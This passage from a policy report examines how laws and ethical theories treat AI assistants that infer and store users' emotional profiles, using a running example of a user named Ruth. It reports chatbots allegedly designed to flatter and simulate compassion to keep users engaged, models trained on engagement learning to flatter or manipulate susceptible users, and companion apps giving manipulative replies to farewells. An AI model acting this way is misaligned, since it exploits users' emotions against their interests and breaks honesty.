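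Deception is usually easier to prove than unfairness. If a company used conversations about mental health for advertising after promising not to, the FTC could compare the promise with what happened. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of sharing customers' health information with advertisers despite promising to keep it private. If Ruth's assistant made no promises about her emotional profile, the FTC would probably have to show that using the profile was unfair, and a few unwanted subscriptions might not count as a substantial injury. Small losses can qualify if many people suffer them, which makes this test somewhat easier to meet than the AI Act's.

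States have similar laws and have begun to use them against chatbot companies. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. The courts have not yet decided whether the company did this or whether it is unlawful. If the states win, a company could be liable for how its assistant responds to users' feelings even if it keeps no profile of those feelings.

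California's general privacy law comes closest to naming emotional profiles. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a company uses to build a profile of someone's "psychological trends" or predispositions. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers have a right to see these inferences even when a company generated them internally. Washington's My Health My Data Act goes further for health information, including information that a company infers from other data. Companies generally need consent to collect it unless they need it to provide a service the consumer requested. So someone in Washington whose assistant inferred depression from their shopping questions would have a stronger claim than someone whose assistant only recorded that they were often in a bad mood.

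### Duties to detect distress and limits on remembering it

Some of these laws require companies to infer users' emotional states, while others restrict such inferences. Much of the apparent conflict disappears when the danger is explicit in the current message. New York's and California's crisis rules apply when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. A company could meet the basic duty with a classifier that scans each message, displays a helpline and then discards the result. This doesn't require a profile, so the company can't use these rules to justify storing months of data about a user's moods.

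The conflict arises in the cases OpenAI's safety summaries are meant for, where a despairing message on Monday makes a factual question on Thursday alarming. Starting in January, if the user is a 16-year-old in New York, the state's new law appears to forbid the assistant from using on Thursday what it learned on Monday, because the 12-hour rule has no safety exception. The law keeps the older duty to detect suicidal thoughts, but that duty wouldn't clearly apply on Thursday, when the teenager hasn't expressed any.

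Other states are moving in the opposite direction. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies to escalate their response to users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. A company can't recognize signs repeated on different days unless it keeps a record of the earlier ones. A company could comply with both kinds of law by treating users in each state differently, but a single national design might break New York's law or fail to meet Oregon's.

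California's SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", and the established methods are questionnaires and interviews, which involve asking people how they feel. This creates a smaller difficulty, because New York will generally forbid chatbots from asking minors about their emotions unprompted. A question asked in direct response to a teenager's statement about suicide should be lawful, but a routine weekly check-in probably wouldn't be.

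Illinois's 2025 law on AI in therapy forbids even licensed therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states, whether or not the AI uses biometric data. A therapist in Illinois therefore couldn't use AI to look for signs of distress in a client's messages, while most states with companion chatbot laws require those chatbots to look for signs of suicidal thoughts in every user's messages.

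Under the EU's GDPR, a flag that a user may be suicidal is health data, and the exception for protecting someone's life applies only if the person is unable to consent. A company that scans everyone's messages would need explicit consent or a specific basis in law. When Facebook expanded its automated suicide detection in 2017, it left out the EU. European users might get less help from software than American users because the law protects sensitive data without clearly allowing its use for suicide detection.

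The table shows how the main rules apply to a profile that an assistant has built only from text.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Covers mood inferred from text? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, emotion recognition | Workplace ban and duty to inform in force; high-risk duties from December 2027 | No, under the Commission's guidelines | None on a text-only profile |
| EU AI Act, manipulation and vulnerability | In force | Yes | Bans uses likely to cause significant harm |
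| GDPR | In force | Yes | Requires a legal basis, usually explicit consent for health data; gives rights of access and objection |
| China's measures | In force since July 2026 | Yes, in services with continuing emotional interaction | Require a response to extreme distress and dependence; ban psychological manipulation |
| New York, first companion law | In force since November 2025 | Yes, in companions | Requires detection of suicidal expressions |
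| New York, second companion law | From 1 January 2027 | Yes | Bars use of personal or well-being information after 12 hours or in a new session, unless an age check shows the user is an adult |
| California SB 243 | In force | Yes, in companions | Requires a crisis protocol; sets no limit on memory |
| California privacy law | In force | Yes | Lets users see psychological inferences about them |
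| FTC Act | In force | Yes | Bans deceptive claims and practices that cause substantial injury |

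## Deciding which uses to permit and which to forbid

In most places, the law lets a company build an emotional profile of an adult who has agreed to it. Whether the law should allow this is partly a moral question, with five main answers. Lawmakers could ban inference about the mind, let each user decide, require companies to act in the user's interests, keep information within the setting where the user gave it, or permit most uses and make companies pay for any harm.

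### Banning inference about the mind

The case for a ban starts from the idea that people need room to think unobserved. Levin (2023) argues that to make sense of our interactions, we need space to reflect between having an emotion and expressing it. If Ruth knows that her assistant is estimating how resentful she is, she may stop using it to work out what she thinks. Nita Farahany, an expert on the ethics of neuroscience, wants international law to recognise a right to cognitive liberty, which would protect people's thoughts from interception, manipulation and punishment (Harvard Gazette, *We should be fighting for our cognitive liberty, says ethics expert*, 2023).

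Much of this work is about devices that read the brain. The ethicists Ienca and Andorno define mental privacy as a right to prevent illegitimate access to information about our brains, according to Discover Magazine. Ruth's assistant sees only sentences she chose to send. But Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, argues that the source of the data shouldn't by itself determine which uses are allowed. If an employer receives a score describing an applicant as emotionally unstable, the applicant faces the same label whether it came from a brain sensor or from old social media posts. In its non-binding 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology, UNESCO also asks governments to treat any data that allow inferences about mental states as sensitive.

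The strongest objection to a ban is that understanding language involves reading emotion. If Ruth writes "My manager has just torn my report apart", an assistant that missed her distress might think the report was physically torn. Removing emotional words wouldn't stop a model from reading emotion, since Koch and colleagues found that a model could still estimate mood with those words masked. Even if a developer could train the ability out of a model, the model would probably become worse at most conversations about people.

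This rules out a ban on reading emotion, but not limits on what is done with the reading. The software can understand Ruth's message without recording "distress: 8 out of 10", comparing her with last month or forecasting how she will feel on Thursday. Horiuchi's proposal would regulate software output once it is linked to an identifiable person and someone treats it as evidence of that person's mental state. It would exempt ordinary next-word prediction but cover a depression score, including one used for the same purpose under a name like "engagement" or "risk".

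Horiuchi would presumptively prohibit only the worst combinations, such as secretly profiling something as sensitive as mental health in order to manipulate a person or make a major decision about them. Other uses would carry duties that grow with the stakes, such as testing accuracy and letting people challenge the result. Because a company would have to justify an inference before relying on it, this approach also answers the objection that a law about "mental data" would make guesses look like facts.

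An assistant that can search old chats can rebuild a profile on demand, so a rule against stored profiles would achieve little unless it also limited what the assistant may retrieve and for what purpose.

### Letting the user decide

One person might enjoy a mood chart that another would find creepy, and a regulator can't know in advance who wants what. That is the best argument for relying on informed consent. A single user may also have mixed feelings about a feature. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) summarises studies in which people valued ChatGPT remembering them but felt that it strained their privacy, and only partly understood what it stored.

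That partial understanding is the main weakness of consent. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that clearer privacy policies can't repair a system that expects people to understand every relevant fact when they agree. This is especially difficult with emotional profiles, because the most revealing facts may not exist yet. When Ruth switches on memory in January, neither she nor the company knows that by June the assistant will have inferred that she fears being abandoned. Richards and Hartzog (2020), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, add that companies can use data about people to manufacture their choices. For example, an assistant that had inferred when Ruth is most agreeable could ask for her consent at those times.

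Supporters of consent can reply that companies should ask narrower questions. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a paper on how AI systems store memories, recommends separate consent before software turns a remark into a lasting emotional score. Users could then correct or delete the score without losing the fact behind it. Horiuchi would also check whether a person who refused would lose something important that they couldn't get elsewhere.

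Narrow consent works reasonably well for a feature that users request and can see working, such as a mood chart. It works badly for offers timed to a user's mood, because the user can't tell which offers their mood triggered and so can't judge whether they still agree to the timing.

### Making the company act for the user

A duty of loyalty moves the burden from the user to the company. Lawyers and trustees already owe this duty to the people who depend on them. Richards and Hartzog would forbid companies to design products or process data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them.

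*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) applies this idea to AI assistants. The developer controls the assistant's memory, personality and training. Users can't check whose interests the assistant serves, and they rely on it more over time. Developers also design assistants to seem attentive and concerned. Lange treats this design as an implied promise to act for the user, even if the terms of service disclaim it.

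A company can break this duty without harming anyone. A trustee who invests a client's money in the trustee's own business has done wrong even if the investment succeeds. Likewise, a company would be disloyal if it used revenue targets to decide when the assistant brought up Ruth's loneliness, even if she enjoyed the conversation. A regulator would therefore avoid a major obstacle under the EU AI Act, having to prove significant harm.

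Critics doubt that a company can be loyal to both its users and its owners. Khan and Pozen, in *Symposium*, point out that Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. They argue that a company whose only paying customers are advertisers has little economic incentive to put users first, and that a duty of loyalty could distract lawmakers from stronger reforms. Subscription companies have a conflict too; Bogen, in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, notes that memory helps keep customers from switching to a competitor.

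In reply, *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (Hartzog and Richards, 2021) proposes adding specific rules to the general duty in five areas, including collection, personalisation and influence. Lange uses a sequence of steps from the law of trusts. A company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must prevent the conflict from affecting its decisions, and if that fails too, it must stop the activity. These replies make the duty more workable, but they also concede part of the criticism, since the specific rules would determine much of what a company may do.

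Loyalty could also lead to more emotional monitoring. Lange argues that developers owe users a duty of care, which includes looking for harms that build up too slowly for a user to notice, such as growing dependence. Lange admits that this gives the developer more power over users, and as a remedy proposes monitoring patterns across many users and having outsiders review the monitoring. This wouldn't necessarily require a file on Ruth.

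### Keeping information in its setting

If Ruth tells her assistant about her panic attacks while asking for advice, she may be glad that it remembers them. She would probably be horrified if it mentioned them in an email it drafted to her manager. If she had agreed to the memory feature and nobody had stolen her data, neither a lack of consent nor a breach of secrecy would fully explain what went wrong.

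Contextual integrity, the theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), does explain it. Under this theory, information should move according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) compares a flow with those norms by specifying the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions on passing it along. In Ruth's case, the recipient changed from an adviser to her manager, and the condition that the information was only for advice disappeared.

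The theory also applies to inferences. Nissenbaum discusses the retailer Target, which analysed purchases to work out which customers were pregnant. She suggests it is common sense that the norms for information about pregnancy would also govern the purchases that reveal it. Companies tend to assume instead that if they may hold shopping records, they may use whatever they infer from them. On Nissenbaum's view, if an assistant inferred depression from Ruth's late-night recipe requests, the norms for health information would also apply to the requests.

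Diamantis argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that the theory would fail in court. A judge would first have to find an established setting that resembles the new one. If the company had broken that setting's norms, the judge would then ask whether its conduct served the setting's purposes or wider social values. Both steps leave plenty of room for argument, which favours companies with money and experience in court. In Ruth's case, her lawyer might compare the assistant to a therapist, while the company's lawyer might compare it to a shop assistant who notices that a customer looks sad and recommends something nice.

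The theory is best used to write rules before any dispute reaches a judge. A regulator could decide that emotional information from private conversations must not reach advertisers, then enforce that rule without debating what an assistant resembles. Diamantis warns that fixing the theory's problems would mean giving up some of its defining features. A fixed rule would lose some sensitivity to circumstances, but companies and users would know in advance what it allows.

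### Permitting most uses and charging for harm

Lawmakers could instead let companies model emotions freely and hold them liable when someone is harmed. Companies could then develop useful features without waiting for permission, and nobody would have to predict which ones were dangerous. There is still little evidence about how companies could use a person's emotions to influence them, so a ban might block useful features to prevent a harm that would not have occurred.

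Solove (2024) points out in *Data Is What Data Does* that software can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data, so nearly all personal data could count as sensitive. He argues for protections proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, using or sharing the data, not for broad permission.

Harm can be very hard to trace. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical cancer survivor who has a legal right not to tell insurers about the illness. The survivor tells a chatbot about a fear of the cancer returning, then later asks it to help with an insurance form. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer, but it refers to regular hospital visits and a career break for health reasons. The insurer's software then rates the applicant as a higher risk. Each step is lawful and looks reasonable alone, but together they expose information the law was meant to protect.

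A different problem is that small losses aren't worth suing over. In the earlier example of a million users, a mood detector led to 810 extra purchases by people in low moods. At €10 each, those purchases would total only €8,100, and none of the buyers could show that they wouldn't have bought the product anyway. Fixed damages, such as the minimum of $1,000 per violation in California's companion chatbot law, would make suing worthwhile. But the law would then have to define a violation, which means deciding in advance which uses to forbid.

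Liability also does nothing about power that a company holds but hasn't used. *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use* (Schneier, 2016) summarises a lecture in which Nissenbaum drew on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination to argue that the ability to interfere in someone's life is itself a harm. A company that knows Ruth's worst fears has that ability even if it behaves well. Defenders of liability can answer that banks and doctors hold similar power and that the law limits how they use it, but this answer is convincing only if limits on use work.

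### Whether limits on use can work

Limits on use have worked in other fields. O'Reilly's *In the age of connected devices, will our privacy regulations be good enough?* cites American laws that restrict credit data to certain decisions and prevent health insurers and employers from using genetic data in theirs. But those decisions leave evidence, such as a rejected application. If a system sends Ruth an offer at four o'clock because it predicts she will be miserable then, she can see the offer but not the reason for its timing.

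A company could break a rule against "using emotional data" without knowing it. Nissenbaum notes that machine learning can group people by their vulnerability to different treatment without naming the groups. An advertising system might learn to respond to users' moods in this way.

Some writers conclude that lawmakers must limit collection too. In *Why Collection Matters*, Brookman and Hans (2013) argue that people have a legitimate interest in whether a company collects their data at all. In *Deregulating Collection*, Nissenbaum (2017) finds it suspicious that regulating only use suits dominant companies' business models so well. But an assistant can't work without receiving messages, so the practical equivalent is to limit how long the company keeps them.

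The criticism of use limits applies most strongly to rules about a company's intentions. Rules about which systems receive which data are harder to evade. If the advertising system never receives Ruth's conversations or anything derived from them, it can't learn from them, whatever its designers want. An inspector can also check whether two systems are connected more easily than they can check a motive. The advertising system could still learn from when Ruth clicks on ads, but it would lose its most revealing source, and the assistant could still understand what she says.

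### Applying the five positions to one assistant

Suppose Ruth's assistant has six functions that respond to her emotions. The table shows how supporters of each position would probably judge them. For the mental privacy position, it uses Horiuchi's version, which does not ban all inference.

| Function | Mental privacy | Consent | Loyalty | Contextual integrity | Liability for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
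| Softening its tone in the current chat | Allow | Allow | Allow, without flattery | Allow | Allow |
| Remembering a bereavement | Allow the fact; restrict a grief score | Allow if she agrees to memory | Allow for her benefit | Allow in personal chats | Allow |
| Showing Ruth her own mood chart | Allow at her request | Allow if she opts in | Allow, with no other use | Allow if only she sees it | Allow |
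| Flagging a possible crisis | Allow with strict safeguards | Allow alerts she chose in advance | May require it | Allow a helpline; justify telling anyone else | Allow; pay for harmful mistakes |
| Timing notifications or upgrade offers by predicted mood | Forbid secret manipulation | Allow with specific consent | Forbid if it puts sales first | Forbid for selling | Allow; pay for harm |
| Passing mood segments to advertisers | Forbid if secret and manipulative | Allow with specific consent | Forbid | Forbid | Allow; pay for harm |

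An assistant can soften its tone using only Ruth's latest message, and doing so makes a bad conversation a little easier. This gives the company little leverage over her unless the gentleness turns into flattery. A loyal assistant could be kind about the harsh email and still tell her that her angry reply was a mistake.

An assistant that remembers Ruth's father died in March can avoid suggesting a Father's Day present. It would need to keep that fact for years, but not a record of her moods. *ZifaMem* (2026), a study of memory in AI companions, treats storing emotional information and modeling how emotions change as separate design choices. So an assistant could remember the death without estimating how quickly Ruth's grief was fading. A seller could still use that fact alone to exploit her grief.

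A mood chart needs many months of data, because a weekday pattern in a shorter record can easily be due to chance. The chart could help Ruth understand herself, but a seller who saw it would also learn when she is usually weakest. Keeping the chart on her own phone would remove most of the seller's advantage. Horiuchi gives the lightest duties to voluntary tools of this kind that process data locally, keep it briefly and don't share it, but a useful chart would need to keep its data for longer.

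Crisis flagging could save a life, and it is the use that most divides the five positions. Detecting an explicit threat requires only the current message, while noticing a slow decline requires weeks of history. Flagging gives the company little commercial leverage, but it could expose something very private. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) assumes that people share their words with an AI system to get a response. A helpline banner stays close to that purpose, whereas a report to the police changes who receives the words and why. Because many alarms would be false, the most defensible default is to show the banner to anyone and alert only a contact whom the user has chosen. Some people would still die who might have lived if the company had called someone, and evidence about detectors can't determine how much privacy is worth giving up to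 save them.

Timing messages by predicted mood covers two different practices. A check-in before a bad afternoon might help Ruth, but mood forecasts are weak, and a reminder she set herself for the day of her performance review would probably work as well. An upgrade offer that afternoon is no more useful to her than one sent at a random time, so the history behind the forecast would only increase the company's leverage over her.

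Mood segments group users by emotional patterns, such as "often low on Sundays". Selling access to them might help pay for a free assistant, but an advertiser can already choose a relevant product from the topic of Ruth's request. The segments require long-term data and extend leverage over Ruth to companies she has never dealt with, and she can't reliably get the information back once they have it.

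All five positions are compatible with the first three functions under suitable conditions. Loyalty and contextual integrity rule out selling based on a user's mood, and the mental-privacy position rules out its secret and manipulative forms. Consent could allow it only if users understood what they had agreed to, and liability only if courts could trace the harm. Neither condition is likely to hold, so people who disagree about the underlying principle could support the same ban.

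### Turning the agreement into limits

An assistant should use emotional information only for the purpose the user shared it for, or for something the user later requests. KC and colleagues recommend that systems store the original setting with each memory and enforce that setting's limits, rather than retrieve anything that seems relevant. This would sometimes make the assistant less helpful. For example, it might plan an exhausting holiday for Ruth because she had mentioned her burnout only in a conversation about work. The main reason for the limit is a value judgment that people should be able to keep parts of their lives separate.

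**Retention time.** Evidence can help to set the length of storage. An estimate of Ruth's current mood can expire with the chat, because moods usually fade within hours. A detector for slow decline needs longer. In the running average that Smit and Snippe used, the share of the weight on readings more than n days old is:

weight on older readings = (1 − λ)ⁿ

With one reading a day and λ at 0.2, readings more than 14 days old carry about 4% of the weight, and those more than 30 days old carry about 0.1%. The company could therefore delete daily readings after a month and keep only the running average, Ruth's normal level, and her usual spread. Ruth could keep a mood chart on her own device for as long as she wanted.

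Deleting data after a short time protects old confidences better than it prevents profiling. Lücke and colleagues found that people's average moods differ by roughly as much as one person's mood varies from day to day. If the same is true of users, and an assistant could read moods as accurately as people rate them, about 93% of the variation in users' 14-day averages would reflect lasting differences between them. So a company that kept only two weeks of data could still tell who was generally unhappy. Readings from text would be less accurate, but a deadline for deletion still can't replace limits on use. Users would also lose some real insights when their data was deleted, and how much privacy justifies that loss is a value judgment.

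**Separation from advertising and engagement systems.** Systems that choose ads, set prices or decide when to send notifications should receive neither emotional profiles nor the conversations behind them. Companies would lose some revenue, and free services might become worse or more expensive. The loss could be small. In the earlier example, going without the mood detector reduced a seller's sales by less than 4%, but the figures were invented, and better targeting could be worth much more. The case for separation doesn't depend on the exact figure, because users gain so little from emotional targeting.

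**What models may be trained to maximise.** Lange distinguishes three kinds of signal. Measures of benefit to users create no conflict of interest. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute for benefit, and a company becomes disloyal if it knows they are misleading but keeps using them because a correction would reduce engagement. Measures of how long users stay or how much they spend create a direct conflict. Suppose a company trains its assistant with this score:

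score = benefit to Ruth + w × probability that she returns tomorrow

Suppose a company trains its model to maximize a reply's benefit to Ruth plus w times the chance that the reply brings her back. An honest reply about her angry email has a benefit of 8 and a 60% chance of bringing her back, while a flattering reply has a benefit of 5 and an 80% chance. The honest reply scores higher only if w is below 15. If w is 20, the honest reply scores 20 and the flattering reply scores 21. The company could truthfully say that its model takes Ruth's wellbeing into account and still be training it to flatter her.

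The simplest rule is to set w to zero and ban substitutes for it, such as session length. Companies would lose a cheap signal and have to spend more to find out whether their assistants help people. The evidence for this limit is stronger than for most. OpenAI linked GPT-4o's flattery partly to training on users' ratings, and in experiments, models learned to manipulate the few simulated users who were susceptible. Enforcement would be difficult, however. Lange warns that current methods struggle to separate engagement from the rest of what a model learns.

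**Stricter rules for minors and companion apps.** A company could keep short safety notes on children but no general emotional profile, and turn off emotional messages they haven't requested. The drawbacks include age checks for adults and less continuity for teenagers who find the assistant comforting. The main experiments on emotional leverage studied adults, so these limits rest mostly on the judgment that children are less able to consent and that mistakes with them are less acceptable.

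There is more direct evidence about companion apps. De Freitas and colleagues found that more than a third of farewells on five commercial apps received manipulative replies. But "companion" is a poor legal category. Lange argues that a general assistant can owe the same duties after someone has used it for months and told it about their life. Lawmakers could base the stricter rules on what a product does, such as starting emotional conversations or discouraging users from leaving. Otherwise, a company might avoid the rules by calling its companion a productivity tool.

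## Telling users and giving them control

Even with these limits, some uses, such as a mood chart or an alert to a friend, would depend on the user's agreement. Ruth can't sensibly accept or refuse an emotional profile if she has no idea what it might contain.

### How people react to seeing what a model inferred

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own chat histories. The tool used in the study extracts facts from a person's messages, draws conclusions that go beyond those facts, and links each conclusion to the messages behind it. For example, it might infer from a request for help with a sick note that someone feels under pressure to work while ill. Participants chose one inference that stood out to them from each of six categories, such as relationships and goals, and the tool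 added the most sensitive remaining inference in each category. This gave participants 215 inferences to rate, 12 each except for one person who had 11.

Participants were more curious than distressed. On five-point scales, their ratings averaged 4.0 for comfort, 4.3 for "interested" and 1.7 for "upset". One compared the tool to a journal. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

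People's comfort with an inference depended on how surprising it was as well as how intrusive. Comfort averaged 4.8 for the 82 inferences that people found least intrusive and least surprising, 3.2 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected, and 1.7 for the 23 that were both intrusive and surprising. A company could therefore make users more comfortable by warning them what to expect, without changing what it infers or how it uses the results, so comfort is a poor measure of how well a disclosure protects them.

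Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. The true figure may be lower, because people tend to accept vague descriptions of their personality. Some errors came from misreading why a person had written something. When one participant pasted in a job advert, the tool treated a detail in it as a fact about that participant. It also treated another participant's single request as a habit. Accurate inferences could also be unwelcome, particularly on emotional subjects. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, didn't think it needed to remember "any sort of emotional things".

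Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the AI company, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside apps that act on the user's behalf. The questions paired each recipient with a different use, so the study can't separate distrust of advertisers from dislike of advertising. One participant found ads less intrusive than an assistant that changes how it talks to its user. Softening its tone may be the least harmful way for an assistant to use what it infers about Ruth's mood, but she might still want to know about it.

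The study's 18 participants were Americans, most of whom used chatbots daily. All were willing to run their chat histories through a research tool, so the people who worry most about privacy probably didn't volunteer. The study tested the researchers' own tool, so it doesn't show which inferences ChatGPT makes.

### What larger surveys add

Surveys about AI that reads emotions have found much less enthusiasm. UMSI's *Feeling unheard* (2025) reports that nearly 600 people in the United States had low comfort with it in all 11 settings they considered, including healthcare. *On manipulation by emotional AI* describes a survey of 2,068 British adults in which 38% were comfortable with toys that respond to a child's emotions and 34% were uncomfortable. A much larger share, 68%, were concerned about where the data would go and who could access it.

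Consent may not be enough to make people accept AI that infers their emotions. Roemmich and Andalibi, in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, gave two groups of American adults (300 and 385 people) 56 scenarios in which an employer or healthcare provider used AI in this way. Every scenario assumed consent and confidentiality, yet the judgments were generally unfavourable. They also varied by purpose, and at work, people judged uses such as improving safety more favourably than medical diagnosis. But imagined consent may feel less real than a choice people make themselves, and employees often can't refuse freely.

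Most of these settings are quite unlike a personal assistant that someone has chosen. Even so, public support for a feature wouldn't show that a particular user wants it. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 200 American adults and found that they supported socially intelligent agents for other people far more than for themselves.

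More accurate inferences may not make users comfortable either. *From Regulation to Support* (2025) notes that many users find precise inferences about their emotions uncomfortable and potentially threatening to their sense of control. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study usually found accurate inferences useful and were usually comfortable with useful ones, but they could see how they might benefit from them.

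### Why consent in advance is weak

Consent given when a user turns on memory can't cover whatever the assistant infers months later. Monteiro and colleagues cite research showing that people struggle to anticipate what a language model can infer from their writing.

Asking later creates another problem, because an assistant is most likely to find something emotional to save when the user is upset. Suppose Ruth writes about her manager's email at eleven at night, and the assistant asks whether it should remember this "to support you better". Saying no could feel like turning down help. The assistant could wait a day before asking. A fixed delay is better than waiting until she seems calm, which would require tracking her mood before she had agreed to it.

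Frequent requests would also tire her. If Ruth sends 20 messages a day and one in ten leads to a new inference, she would have to answer about 730 requests a year. She would probably soon start pressing "yes" without reading them.

Supporters of consent can reply that users don't need to foresee every inference if they can see each one and reject it. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study used the linked messages to work out where the tool had gone wrong, and one wanted to tell the chatbot that she had asked only once. This approach works well for factual mistakes, but judgments of character are harder to correct, because the linked messages may come mostly from Ruth's bad days.

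Seeing a profile can also make people less worried than they should be. Monteiro and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people became less concerned about privacy after viewing a dashboard of their data. If the company still uses the profile to sell things, users who feel reassured may be worse off than if they had stayed suspicious.

### Which controls stop what

If the assistant tells users when it infers something about them, it can't add to their profiles without their knowledge. For example, it could show a user the proposed note "Criticism at work tends to upset you" and wait for them to keep, change or reject it. Notices make sense only for lasting conclusions, because a notice for every mood reading would interrupt users too often. The assistant could save routine conclusions for a monthly review and not use them until then.

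A readable profile, with a date and source for each entry, lets a user discover that her assistant has recorded her sister's panic attacks as her own. If the assistant can also search her old chats, a list of saved notes doesn't show everything it could infer about her. The profile page also needs a button that makes the assistant write the fullest emotional description of her it can from all the data it can access.

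Correcting an entry doesn't remove the messages that led to it, so the software might later reach the same wrong conclusion. It should mark those messages so that it won't use them to draw that conclusion again.

When a user deletes a message, the software should also delete or revise whatever it derived from that message. If Ruth deletes her message about the email, the assistant should also delete the note that her manager criticised her, and reconsider whether she is "sensitive to criticism" without that evidence. It can do this only if it has recorded which conclusions depend on which messages. The software can subtract a day's reading exactly from a running average only if it still has that reading. Deleting daily readings early therefore makes it harder to undo one later, but early deletion is still better because old readings soon have so little effect on the average. Removing a message's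 influence from a trained model is much harder, which is a good reason not to train on emotional conversations without separate permission.

Many people will want an assistant to remember their projects but not their feelings. A separate switch for emotional inference would allow this, whereas with a single memory switch they must accept both or lose both. The separate switch can stop the assistant from saving moods, comparing them over time, forecasting them and searching old chats for emotional patterns, though the assistant will still understand that an upset message is upset.

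Expiry dates limit how long a bad month can affect later conversations. Some participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted inferences that were useful for only one task to disappear when it ended. Processing on the user's device keeps the profile away from the company's staff and from anyone who breaks into its servers. But software on Ruth's phone could still use the profile to choose when to show her an offer, so she would also need a limit on how the profile is used.

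### Protecting the data or preventing the inference

Engineers have tried to solve some of these problems with technical safeguards. *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms* (Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi, 2025) reviewed 62 papers published between 2019 and 2024. Of these, 39 described the input data, such as faces or speech, as sensitive. Only six considered the nature of the inferences the system makes about how someone feels.

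That imbalance affects what the safeguards can do. The most common protection against leaks was federated learning, in which devices train a shared model without sending raw data to a central server. Ruth's messages could stay on her phone and still help train a model that estimates moods, including hers. Differential privacy makes it hard to tell whether a particular person's data contributed to a result, but a model trained this way can still estimate Ruth's mood from her next message. Some developers generate synthetic examples to avoid collecting sensitive data, but Chowdhary and colleagues cite critics who argue that these examples still retain information about the real people whose data they are based on.

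Only two of the 62 papers describe attempts to prevent emotion inference itself. One method altered images of faces so that software couldn't recognise fleeting expressions that people were trying to suppress, and the other added noise to speech so that software couldn't detect emotion in it. A similar method for text would have to change the words, which the assistant needs in order to help.

Dash and colleagues built a tool, Attribution Shield, that does change the words, though it aims to hide personal information in general. It warns users that a message could lead to a sensitive note and suggests a less personal version. It might turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a question about strategies for quitting. The researchers tested two ways of adapting language models for this task, on about 36 messages that had caused ChatGPT to save a note. GPT-4o judged 94.4% of the rewrites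 from one version and 100% from the other to be less personal than the originals. Two of the researchers judged that the rewrites preserved the usefulness of ChatGPT's answer in 87% and 91% of cases.

These results are promising for requests for information, but the test was small and measured only which wording was *more* private. A question about quitting cannabis still suggests that the person asking may use it. ChatGPT's answers also changed little when the researchers removed the earlier conversation, so these messages may have been unusually easy to make impersonal. If Ruth's message about her manager became "How can someone cope with harsh feedback?", she would get general advice when she may have wanted comfort. The rewriting would also have to happen before the message reached the assistant's maker.

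### A disclosure that could turn out to be false

A company could describe almost any use of emotional information with a sentence like this:

> We may use information from your interactions, including inferences, to personalise your experience and improve our services.

That covers a mood chart and an upgrade offer timed to a bad afternoon equally well. An invented assistant called Juniper could offer this instead, next to the switch that turns the feature on (its error rate is also invented):

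> Juniper adjusts its tone to how you seem to feel in the current chat but doesn't save that estimate. If you turn on Mood Memory, Juniper will estimate your mood each day from what you write and save notes about what tends to upset or cheer you. It uses these for your mood chart and to decide when to ask how you are. In our tests, one note in five was wrong. We delete daily estimates after 30 days and notes after six months. We never use them, or the chats behind them, to choose ads, set prices or time offers, and we don't share them with other companies. You can read, correct or delete any note and see the messages behind it. Turning Mood Memory off deletes everything it saved and stops Juniper searching old chats for patterns in your feelings. Your other memories stay. Juniper shows a helpline if you mention suicide, whether Mood Memory is on or off.

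The vague sentence would be true whatever the company did. Almost all the promises in the statement from Juniper's makers are specific enough to break, so outsiders can test them and regulators can enforce them. Knowing the error rate also gives Ruth a reason to doubt a note that calls her unusually sensitive.

An accurate disclosure can still fail if people misunderstand it. Before launch, the company could ask readers what would happen to last month's notes if they turned the feature off, or whether Monday's conversation could affect Thursday's ads. If many answered wrongly, the company should rewrite the disclosure.

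### Harms that remain after good disclosure

Knowing about a tactic doesn't necessarily stop it from working. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, many people kept replying to a chatbot while telling it they wanted to leave. A user who depends on an assistant for comfort may also accept terms she understands and dislikes, because refusing would mean losing that comfort. Offering her a version without the emotional profile helps only if it supports her about as well.

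Ruth's assistant may also learn about her sister's panic attacks and her manager's temper, but neither of them has seen the disclosure or can use the controls. Monteiro and colleagues also found that the tool sometimes inferred things about a participant from messages written by someone else who shared the account.

The disclosure may also be wrong. OpenAI's documentation said that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless users asked. Dash and colleagues found health information in the saved notes of about 35% of their participants, although users had rarely asked ChatGPT to save anything. The figure is approximate because GPT-4o's labels for personal data matched the researchers' only 74% of the time. Still, a user who trusted the documentation could have been wrong about what was in her notes.

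## Auditing a system for emotional profiling and its misuse

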